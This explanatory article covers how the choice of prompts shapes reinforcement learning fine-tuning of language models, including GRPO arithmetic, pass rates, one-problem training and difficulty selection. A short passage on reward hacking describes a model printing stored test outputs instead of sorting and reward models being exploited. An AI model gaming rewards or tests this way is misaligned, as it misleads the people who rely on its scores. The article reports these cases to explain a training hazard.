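# How the choice of training prompts shapes behavior learned during reinforcement learning fine-tuning

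## How training prompts enter a reinforcement learning update

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset so that it follows instructions, solves problems and refuses requests it should not fulfil. In supervised fine-tuning, the data includes worked answers, and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the developer supplies only prompts. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

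OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), are an early example. The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers, with no human answers attached. The tasks the model could earn a reward for therefore depended on what those customers had asked.

A training prompt is the whole input that the model must answer, including any system instructions and tool descriptions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how every question given to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, was wrapped in a template with instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of the open Tülu 3 models, put eight worked examples before each grade-school math problem.

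### One training step

The model being trained is a policy, meaning it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. A rollout is an answer sampled from the policy during training. If the model uses tools, the rollout is the whole sequence of its actions.

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the prompt set.
2. Sample several rollouts from the policy for each prompt.
3. Score every rollout.
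4. Subtract from each score a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually earns on that prompt. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
5. Adjust the network's weights slightly, so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative one less probable.

For DeepSeek-R1-Zero a step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, hence 512 scored answers, and training ran for 10,400 steps.

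When a program can check an answer, it serves as the verifier, either comparing a final number with the known result or running code against test cases. *Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such scores. No program can check whether a story is good, so for such prompts developers train a reward model, a second network that learns from human or machine judgments to score answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and the reward model learned to predict which of two answers they would prefer.

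When a training run mixes different kinds of prompts, the prompt also determines which scorer is used. In DeepSeek-R1's training, verifiers scored the answers to mathematics, coding and logic prompts. DeepSeek's engineers assigned each general prompt to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and a different reward model scored the answers in each. The same answer can therefore receive a different reward if its prompt is moved to the other set.

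Most experiments on language models use one of two algorithms, which differ mainly in the baseline of step 4. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and video games. PPO gets its baseline from a learned value function, which in language model training is usually another large network that predicts the reward still to come. PPO also limits each update. Its objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and stops increasing once that ratio has moved past a set margin (20%, say) in the favorable direction.

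Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, keeps the restraint and drops the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed it because the value network is typically about as large as the policy, and hard to train when only the last token of an answer receives a score. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts on the same prompt and compares them with one another:

advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − m) / σ

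Here rᵢ is the reward of the rollout, m is the mean reward of its group and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because GRPO calculates an advantage only by comparing a rollout with the others in its group, developers often use far more rollouts per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). With both algorithms, they commonly add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model.

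### What the developer chooses in the objective

Leave the penalty aside, and write D(x) for the share of prompt x in the prompt set, π(y | x) for the probability that the policy answers x with y, and r(x, y) for the reward. The basic objective is the expected reward, over answers and over prompts:

J(π) = Σ D(x) × [ Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y) ]

The inner sum runs over answers, and the outer sum runs over prompts. When the reward is 0 or 1, the inner sum is the probability that a rollout on x receives a reward of 1. This probability is the prompt's pass rate, p, and J is the average pass rate over the prompt set.

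Training changes the policy π but not the prompt distribution D, which the developer chooses. The mathematics provides no reason to prefer one D over another. A prompt listed twice counts double, and one missing from the set has zero weight, so the model's response to it would be neither rewarded nor penalized.

Including a prompt does not guarantee learning, because the policy can be rewarded only for answers it samples. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the exact string. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-8B produced it in none of 10,000 samples before training and in none afterwards. The obstacle was the all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit for near misses raised the smaller Qwen3-1.7B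 from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the strict reward.

### Pass rates and silent groups

If each rollout earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is p. Since 0 and 1 equal their own squares, the mean of the squared reward is also p, so the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variance is zero when the policy always fails or always passes, and largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5.

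The variance matters because the update works by comparison. Suppose k of the G rollouts in a group pass. Their mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation σ is √(k(G − k))/G. With G = 8 and k = 2, GRPO gives each passing rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Now add up the pushes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the total for the prompt is σ × (a − b), where a is the average direction in weight space that makes the passing answers more probable and b is the corresponding average for the failing answers. The number that GRPO divides by thus reappears as a multiplier on the update. (The identity holds for the first update after sampling, with clipping and the KL penalty left out.)

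When all G rollouts pass, or all fail, σ is zero and no rollout beats the average. Such a group is silent: GRPO learns nothing from its rewards. All rollouts pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so a group is silent with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

At p = 0.5 and G = 8, each term is 1/256, so about 0.8% of groups are silent. At p = 0.05, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.95^8, so about 66% of groups are silent. The table also includes the group sizes DeepSeek used for R1-Zero (16) and DeepSeekMath (64).

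| Pass rate p | Reward variance | Silent, G = 8 | Silent, G = 16 | Silent, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The figures are the same for easy prompts, with 0.95 in place of 0.05 and so on.

Many prompts in real prompt sets have pass rates near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using pass rates from 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They found that 44% of groups would be silent at G = 8 and 17% at G = 64. The model had passed either every attempt or none on 11% of the problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) counted only the prompts on which every rollout failed. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these were 41.7% of MATH, a set of competition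 problems, and 79.2% of the harder DAPO-MATH. A full pass of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

A silent group, in which every answer receives the same reward, uses computing time but provides no reward signal, so some developers filter such groups out. If these groups are kept, the KL penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference model, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that on hard prompts this can undo earlier learning. PPO does not use groups, and its value network can assign nonzero advantages even when every sampled answer fails, but the update then has no successful answer to reinforce.

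GRPO's division by σ increases the relative weight of easy and hard prompts. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, performs gradient ascent on the unweighted average pass rate. Its update is proportional to σ², which approaches p(1 − p) in large groups. With the division, the update is proportional to σ, which approaches √(p(1 − p)). The division therefore multiplies a prompt's weight by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5, about 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95, and about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99.

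GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards gives hard prompts more weight, but a prompt with a pass rate of p = 0.5 still gets the largest update. A prompt with p = 0.05 receives 19% of that update under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, and 44% under GRPO with very large groups, if passing and failing answers differ equally in direction on both prompts. With groups of eight, the GRPO figure falls to 25%, because most groups on the hard prompt contain only failing answers and produce no update. Bay and Yearick found that small groups also weaken the effect across Big-Math. The division raised the share of the total update going to problems with p below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 13.9% to 24.7% in the large-group limit, but only from 14.3% to 17.0% in a simulated run with groups of eight. Their simulation used one adjustable number per prompt and no language model, so it confirms the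 arithmetic but doesn't show whether the extra weight improves a real network.

### How one prompt changes the answers to others

In that simulation, training on one prompt had no effect on the others. In a language model, all prompts share the same weights, so a step that raises the pass rate on one prompt also shifts the answers to others, including prompts outside the training set. Without this sharing, training on 30,000 prompts would improve the answers only to those prompts.

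Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) define this effect in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. Let p(x) be the pass rate on prompt x, and let ∇p(x) be its gradient, the direction in the model's weight space that raises it fastest. A small step of size η along ∇p(x) changes the pass rate on another prompt x′ by roughly η times the inner product of ∇p(x) and ∇p(x′). If the inner product is positive, the step raises the pass rate on both prompts, which they call positive interference. If it is negative, the pass rate rises on x and falls on x′. Some developers train for pass@k, which counts a prompt as solved if any of k attempts passes. This multiplies each prompt's contribution to the update by k(1 − p(x))^(k − 1), which favors hard prompts. Barakat and colleagues prove that if the hard prompts interfere negatively with the rest, the success rate on a single attempt can fall while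 pass@k rises.

Because prompts share weights, training on one prompt can spread or suppress a mistake on another. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a transformer of about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplications. The verifier accepted the right product and one wrong two-digit string per prompt, and they varied only how many prompts accepted the same wrong string. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong string was accepted on only one prompt, training cut that share to 2.5%, because the other 63 prompts penalized the string and the shared weights carried the penalty over. When all 64 prompts accepted the same string, the share averaged 16% across ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%. Giving each prompt separate parameters removed the effect of how many prompts accepted the string. The model is very small, and the learning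 rate affected whether the share of wrong answers rose or fell during training. But at every learning rate at which training converged, the share was higher when more prompts accepted the same wrong string. For language models, *SimHack* (2026) estimates such influences between individual training prompts.

In larger models, the spillover appears in benchmark scores. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions related to two English-language problem sets in its reinforcement learning stage, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved on every mathematics benchmark in the comparison, including the Chinese ones. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained on roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction following. Its score on the grade-school problems of GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while its average on six safety tests, a subject the prompts did not cover, fell from 87.2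 to 85.5. A drop of that size in one model may be noise, especially since the developers chose the final version for its scores on mathematics and instruction following.

Clay and colleagues tested how widely an update affects a model's abilities by rewarding each answer with a random number between 0 and 1, so the reward carried no information. After training on 100 mathematics prompts, a supervised fine-tuned version of the open model OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K but lost only two or three points on general knowledge and instruction following. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three abilities collapsed. Training also repeated each prompt in the smaller set far more often, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the prompts' breadth from that of the set's size.

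### The behaviors and the properties of a prompt set

Refusal means declining a request because it is harmful, such as a request for a convincing fake email from a bank. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Abstention means declining because the question has no answer or the model does not know it. A model should abstain, for example, when a word problem gives the price of apples and asks for the shopkeeper's age. Some papers also call abstention refusal, so a "refusal rate" can mean different things in different papers.

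Reward hacking is earning the reward without doing what the designers intended. A model asked to write a sorting program might instead store the expected outputs of the visible tests and print them. Li and colleagues cite AI judges that accept answers made of non-word symbols. DeepSeek did not use reward models on R1-Zero's reasoning prompts because it had seen such reward models exploited during large-scale training. For R1, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

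If the training prompts include no harmful requests, the model cannot be rewarded for refusing one. Including such requests is not enough to teach refusal if the reward favors compliance. InstructGPT's labelers prioritized helpfulness when judging answers for training, even on potentially harmful requests, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

Experiments on prompt sets vary composition, difficulty or coverage, and often more than one at once. Composition is the mix of subjects, sources and wording in the set, including the share of harmful requests. For example, 45.6% of the customer prompts that OpenAI collected for the InstructGPT reward model asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and 3.5% were classification tasks.

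Difficulty is measured by the pass rate, p, which depends on both the prompt and the policy. Although MATH and DAPO-MATH are both pure mathematics, the same model failed every attempt on about twice as large a share of DAPO-MATH prompts as MATH prompts. Difficulty also changes during a run. A prompt that starts at p = 0.5 at first produces groups containing both correct and incorrect responses, but once the model has mastered it, every response is correct and the group provides no learning signal.

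Coverage is how closely the range of situations in the prompt set matches the range the model encounters in use. More than 96% of OpenAI's data was in English, so changing the balance between stories and summaries would have done little for a customer writing in another language. Clay and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the probability that the base model already assigns to good answers, which is closer to a pass rate.

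## Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that training on a single problem can improve a model's mathematics nearly as much as training on thousands. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model specialized in mathematics. It solved 36.0% of MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, before training and 73.6% after GRPO training on one problem. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, also gave 73.6%. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem, 35.9% with the 1,209, and 36.7% with the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set.

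To choose the problem, Wang and colleagues trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and recorded its accuracy on each one in every pass through the set. They then ranked the problems by how much that accuracy varied from pass to pass. The problems ranked 1st and 13th gave the best results. Because the ranking needs a run on the larger set, the method saves no computing time, and they present it as an observation rather than a better way to train. Using one problem did not reduce the amount of training either. They copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight answers to each copy, so 2,000 steps used about two million answers to the same question.

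The top-ranked problem concerns wind on a sail. The pressure varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed, and the model must find the speed that produces a given pressure. The last step is to take the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.70, though the answer key has 12.8. Before training, the model usually got everything right up to that step. Of 128 attempts, 57.8% ended at 12.7 and 6.3% at 12.8. Correcting the key made little difference to the MATH-500 score after training, which was 73.4% with the corrected key and 74.8% with the original. Training with a key of 4, a wrong answer that the model can learn to give, resulted in a score of only 57.0%, lower than the 64.4% from training with a large number that the model never guessed.

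### Gains after the model had solved the problem

The model's accuracy on its one training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising. When the model trained on the sail problem, its average across six tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When it trained on the 13th-ranked problem, about a line cutting a circle, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, the model's answers to it turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

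If every rollout passed, all the advantages would be zero and the rewards would provide no training signal. However, the training objective included an entropy bonus, which favors spreading probability over more possible next words, and the added variety produced an occasional failure. When one answer in a group of eight fails, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and each passing answer +0.38. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the solved problem then limits exploration, because the update penalizes any new way of writing that makes the model fail the problem. This fits their finding that scores improved little after step 150 without the bonus.

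The gains also spread to other subjects. Training on the circle problem raised accuracy on geometry from 39.0% to 63.4% and on number theory from 24.2% to 83.9%. Training on a number theory problem, ranked 11th, raised number theory accuracy only to 66.1%. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, training on the circle problem raised the score from 48.0% to 55.8% on the easier part and from 30.2% to 33.4% on the harder part, whereas training on the 1,209 problems lowered both scores.

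Wang and colleagues trained a model on each of 14 problems separately, and 12 of them raised its MATH-500 score to between 64.0% and 74.4%. Of the other two, one had a wrong answer key and one was too difficult, so the model almost never earned a reward on either. Its score still rose to 54.0% with the first and 45.0% with the second.

### What the model could already do

The model improved with hardly any reward, which suggests that it had little to learn. Wang and colleagues explain that the base model could already reason and that training made it use this ability, since one example adds almost no knowledge. A test without training supports their explanation. When they put the sail problem and a model-written solution into the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its average score rose from 22.4% to 37.4%. Training on the problem instead raised it to 40.2%.

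Part of that ability was finishing an answer properly. On MATH-500, about 40% of the small model's answers ended in repetition, and about 40% did not put the final answer in a box as required. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the model on the sail problem with a reward for any final answer the verifier could read, right or wrong. Its score rose to 65.4% on MATH-500 and to 29.2% on the six-test average. In the matching run, rewarding correct answers raised the scores to 72.8% and 35.0%. Rewarding the format alone reproduced about four fifths of the gain on MATH-500 and two thirds of the gain in the average.

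The remaining gain depended on the wording of the problem. When Wang and colleagues cut the prompt down to the cube root of 2048, the step the model most often got wrong, the average reached only 30.0%, barely above the result with the format reward. They think the full problem helps because it makes the model write out several kinds of step.

Training on one problem also comes closest to matching training on 1,209 problems in the model where the match was originally found. The table gives average scores over the six tests for the sail problem and the larger set.

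| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the larger set's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |

The last model had already learned long step-by-step reasoning by imitation. When it was trained on one problem, its scores began to fall after about 100 steps. When it was trained on sixteen, it scored 47.9%. All the scores after training are somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and used the same tests to choose which version to report.

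### A problem that made the model worse

Training on a different single problem can reduce accuracy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on one geometry question about an angle between parallel lines. Over 58 steps, the average answer shrank from 510.7 tokens (word pieces) to 45.7, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.650 to 0.484. Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 steps, before the accuracy dropped.

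The correct answer was 40, and the rewarded rollout was just that number in a box, with no reasoning. The model rarely solved the problem, so few other rollouts were rewarded alongside this lucky guess. If one rollout in eight passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, regardless of its content. The update therefore trained the model to answer without showing its reasoning, which it then did on other problems too.

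A low pass rate cannot be the only difference between this question and the sail problem. If the verifier accepted only 12.8, the sail problem's initial pass rate was about 6%, and all eight attempts would have failed about 60% of the time. But an answer that reached 12.8 normally contained a correct derivation up to the last step, so the reward reinforced the derivation too.

To compare a wider range of problems, the researchers did 30 training runs, each on a single problem. They called a problem easy if the model had solved it in all eight attempts, hard if it had solved it in none, and medium otherwise. The untrained model scored 64.0% on MATH-500 in this comparison.

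| Ten problems each | Average reward at the start | MATH-500 afterwards | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.70 to 0.88 | 65.0 to 68.6 | 66.3 |
| Medium | 0.59 to 0.81 | 64.6 to 72.0 | 67.3 |
| Hard | 0.00 to 0.43 | 48.0 to 71.4 | 63.5 |

Training on any of the easy or medium problems raised the score at least slightly. Three of the hard problems never produced a reward and changed the score by little more than a point. The hard problems that the model did learn to "solve" caused the large losses, but also two gains of more than six points. Eight attempts also give only a coarse measure of difficulty, since the starting rewards of the easy and medium groups overlap and one "hard" problem began at 0.43.

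In these runs, training on the best single problem raised the MATH-500 score by eight points, compared with nearly 38 in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Both used the same model, but it started near 65% in these runs and at 36% in the earlier experiment. The format reward also brought the model to about 65%, so the later evaluation probably avoided most of the formatting failures from the start. These runs may also have been shorter, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

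With whole sets of problems, the medium ones did best. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average over five tests was 38.1% after training on medium problems, 37.6% on the full set, 33.6% on easy problems and 31.9% on hard ones. The lead over the full set is too small to rely on, especially as the paper elsewhere puts the full set at 36.7%. The deficit of the hard problems is clearer, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B it was larger: 35.5%, against 46.7% for the full set and 36.1% with no training. (The next section returns to sets made only of hard problems.)

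The researchers also looked for these differences inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, each active on certain words. Training on medium problems strengthened features active on words such as "substituting" and "simplifying", while training on hard problems strengthened those active on connectives such as "therefore". That fits the idea that hard problems reward text that only resembles reasoning, though a correlation with certain words doesn't show what the features do.

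The researchers made the hard problems more useful by putting the known answer into the question and asking for one of the original numbers instead. Training on these reversed problems raised the average from 31.9% to 36.9%.

### When the reward ignores correctness

If the model already has most of the ability before training, the reward may matter less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on the sail problem for 20 steps with only the entropy bonus and no reward. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 63.4%.

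Clay and colleagues show that such effects depend on both the prompts and the model. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, its accuracy rose on two mathematics tests. When they used 10,000 everyday chat prompts instead, its accuracy barely improved on one test and fell on the other. But a similarly narrow set, as described earlier, more than halved OLMo 3's score on grade-school mathematics.

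Clay and colleagues attribute this to what each model tends to write. A common answer turns up more often among the rollouts, so random rewards reinforce it more often, which helps if the common answer is right. This can't be the full mechanism, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so random scores should penalize common answers as often as they reward them. Something else in the training must favor common answers. Still, the result means that a higher score after training a Qwen2.5-Math model doesn't show that the model learned anything from the reward, unless a comparison run used a reward without information.

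As with the film quotation in the previous section, the model's starting point limits what it can learn from a real reward. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the AIME, a difficult school competition. The model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 10.2% afterwards. When they first raised the starting rate to 26.6% by supervised fine-tuning on the correct solution, the same reinforcement learning raised it to 85.9%. When they first suppressed the answer so that the starting rate was 0%, the rate remained at 0% after reinforcement learning.

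This does not establish a fixed threshold, since the sail problem started at about 6% and its training accuracy soon approached 100%. Partial credit helped again. With credit for five intermediate steps, the unmodified model reached 92.2% on the AIME problem, so a prompt that is useless with one reward can be useful with another.

### New problems made from old ones

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that more varied prompts help, which suggests that one problem is not enough in general. The paper starts from the observation that a strong model runs out of useful problems, since a problem gives no training signal when every rollout passes. While Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 12,000 MATH problems, the share on which all eight rollouts passed rose above 50% within 50 steps and settled near 75%.

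They made such problems useful again by joining them in pairs. In one pair, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, and the answer is 7. The second is to simplify an expression containing the number 1. In the joined problem, X is the sum, and Y, defined as 6 less than X, replaces the 1. The model must solve the first part to find the value of Y it needs for the second, and the verifier checks only the final answer.

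Training on 12,000 joined problems instead of the 12,000 originals raised the average score on six tests in mathematics and other subjects from 28.1% to 30.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 31.2% to 33.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 40.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model. A 30-billion-parameter model gained 11.5 points, but much of that gain may reflect a weak baseline, since the model scored only 29.2% after training on the original problems, well below the 14-billion-parameter model's 37.5%.

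Three comparisons on the 4-billion model separate variety from sheer quantity and length:

- When Xu and colleagues built a large joined set from only 1,000 original problems, the average was 28.0%, no better than ordinary training. A set of similar size that used every original problem as the final part reached 31.4%.
- Placing two problems one after the other without linking them gave 24.8%, so a longer prompt is not what helps.
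- When they supplied the intermediate value, so that the model no longer had to work it out, the average fell back to 28.0%.

Joining problems also made lucky answers rare. Only 0.43% of the analyzed rollouts reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate value. In the angle question, a guess alone could earn the full reward.

### How many prompts are enough

The number of prompts in a training set is a poor measure of what a model can learn from it. One problem is nearly enough when the model can already do the task, its rewarded answers contain sound reasoning, and its main weakness is inconsistency. More problems help once the model solves the old ones every time, or when it needs to combine steps in ways the old ones don't require. These results come almost entirely from mathematics and from models of up to 30 billion parameters. They give no reason to expect that one prompt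 would be enough for a model that handles a wider range of tasks, and Wang and colleagues reject the idea that larger sets are useless.

The tests in these four papers measured mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction following. None measured refusal or honesty, such as whether a model declines a harmful request or admits that it does not know. A rise of 38 points on MATH-500 is compatible with any change in those behaviors, including none. The sail problem contains no harmful request, so training on it could affect refusal only through the shared weights. A model can abstain on a mathematics problem, but the reward discourages this, because "I don't know" always receives a reward of 0, while a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right receives 0.1 on average.

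## Training on only the hardest problems

In the previous section, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worse after training on problems it had never solved in eight attempts than after training on the full set. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. When only a tenth of the available prompts could be used, training on the hardest tenth gave the largest gain on every model and task they tried.

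To measure difficulty, they had the model answer each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems five times before training it, then ranked the problems by the share of correct answers. On a second task, tracking seven objects through a series of swaps, the model answered each problem ten times. They then ran GRPO separately on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth from around the median and a random tenth. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points.

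| Task and model | Easy | Medium | Random | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

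In their summary, Pikus and colleagues report gains of up to 47% from hard examples and 3 to 15% from easy ones. But the largest gain in their tables is 40.3 points, and three of the seven results for easy examples (0.8, 29.6 and 36.5 points) fall outside the stated range.

A developer who doesn't measure difficulty would end up with a random subset rather than an easy one. On GSM8K, the hard subset beat the random one by only 1 to 5 points. On object tracking, the lead was 4 to 15 points, but each subset had about 12 prompts and the test had 125 problems.

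Some of Qwen3-14B's improvement on GSM8K may have little to do with arithmetic. The model gained 39 points, so it can't have started above 61%, yet the smaller Tülu 3 model scored 84% on the same test before its reinforcement learning stage. Qwen3-14B may have been losing points because of the format or length of its answers, as the small Qwen model did on MATH-500.

### Why the easy problems taught so little

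Each training step used a single prompt, so the model learned nothing from a step when its answers were all right or all wrong. When Qwen3-4B trained on easy GSM8K problems, only about 37 of 1,000 steps produced both right and wrong answers, compared with 341 on the hard problems. Across all the models and subsets, the share of these useful steps accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the gains (R² = 0.66). Because the runs had the same number of steps but very different numbers of useful ones, they don't show whether a useful step on a hard problem improves the model more than one on an easy problem.

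The result for Llama supports this explanation. Llama started out much weaker on GSM8K, so even its easiest problems gave mixed results in 20.9% of the steps, and the gap between the easy and hard subsets shrank to less than four points.

Pikus and colleagues also tested the four versions of Qwen3-4B on 15 much harder problems from the 2025 AIME, allowing eight attempts at each. Only the version trained on hard problems improved on the original model, solving six problems compared with the original's five. The version trained on medium problems solved four. A one-problem difference on one model is weak evidence of better generalization.

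A second comparison, which split 1,000 GSM8K problems at a pass rate of 25%, gives better support for leaving out easy problems. Qwen3-4B scored 84% after training on the 409 problems below that rate, compared with 70% after training on the 591 easier ones and 77% after training on all 1,000. Qwen3-8B scored 86% after training on the 371 hard problems and 85% after training on the full set.

### When the hardest problems don't help

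Leaving out the hardest problems can also work. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models on four subjects from MATH, which grades each problem's difficulty from 1 to 5. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran GRPO on either all five levels or only levels 1 to 3. Training on levels 1 to 3 took about 45% as many steps. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

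| Model | Accuracy after levels 1–3 | Accuracy after levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | 46.9% | 47.0% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better even on hard test problems when it was trained without hard problems. It solved 29.0% of level 4 problems and 14.9% of level 5 problems, compared with 24.9% and 12.5% after training on all levels. To check whether the easier set helped only because it was smaller, Yadav and colleagues trained the same model on a random sample of the same size from all five levels. This version scored lower than the one trained on the full set, so the benefit came from which problems they removed. They also repeated the main comparison on the smallest model with all its weights trainable and saw a similar pattern.

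They argue that small models lack the capacity for long chains of reasoning, so the hardest problems add noise to the updates. But if the reward depended only on correctness, a problem the model never solves would produce only silent groups, which add no noise. Their reward also included points for formatting, so wrong answers to the same problem could earn different rewards. The update would then change how the model formats its answers without teaching it to solve the problem. Answer length may also have mattered, since the two larger models often went wrong partway through long answers to level 5 problems or reached the length limit before finishing.

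Training on easier problems sometimes led to higher test scores than training on problems from the same source as the test. On MATH problems with numerical answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.6% after training on the easier GSM8K and 39.0% after training on all levels of MATH. The 3-billion-parameter model also scored higher with GSM8K (54.1% against 51.2%), but the smallest model scored lower (16.3% against 20.2%). Yadav and colleagues expect harder data to help models with 70 billion parameters or more, but they did not test models that large.

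### Difficulty depends on the base model

The two findings are compatible if difficulty is measured by the model's pass rate, p. Pikus and colleagues gave grade-school problems to fairly capable models, which could sometimes solve many of the "hardest" ones. A model with p = 0.2 on a problem fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so a test with five attempts can make the problem look impossible. The small models were given competition problems, and even after training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only about one in seven at level 5. Selecting the hardest problems therefore moves the pass rate toward 0.5 for a strong model and toward 0 for a weak one.

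In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this more directly by controlling what their models learned beforehand. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. The evaluation counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct.

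On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on a single attempt but not pass@128 (at least one success in 128 attempts). It made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model usually failed but sometimes solved, did raise pass@128 on problems with more than 10 operations, by up to 42%. This improvement disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too far beyond those in pre-training.

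Pass@128 can detect very low pass rates. At p = 0.01, a model solves a problem at least once in 128 attempts about 72% of the time, although 92% of groups of eight would contain no successes and so give no learning signal. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves at least once in many, and measuring again as the model improves. Developers who follow this advice must still decide how many rollouts to use to find the rare successes.

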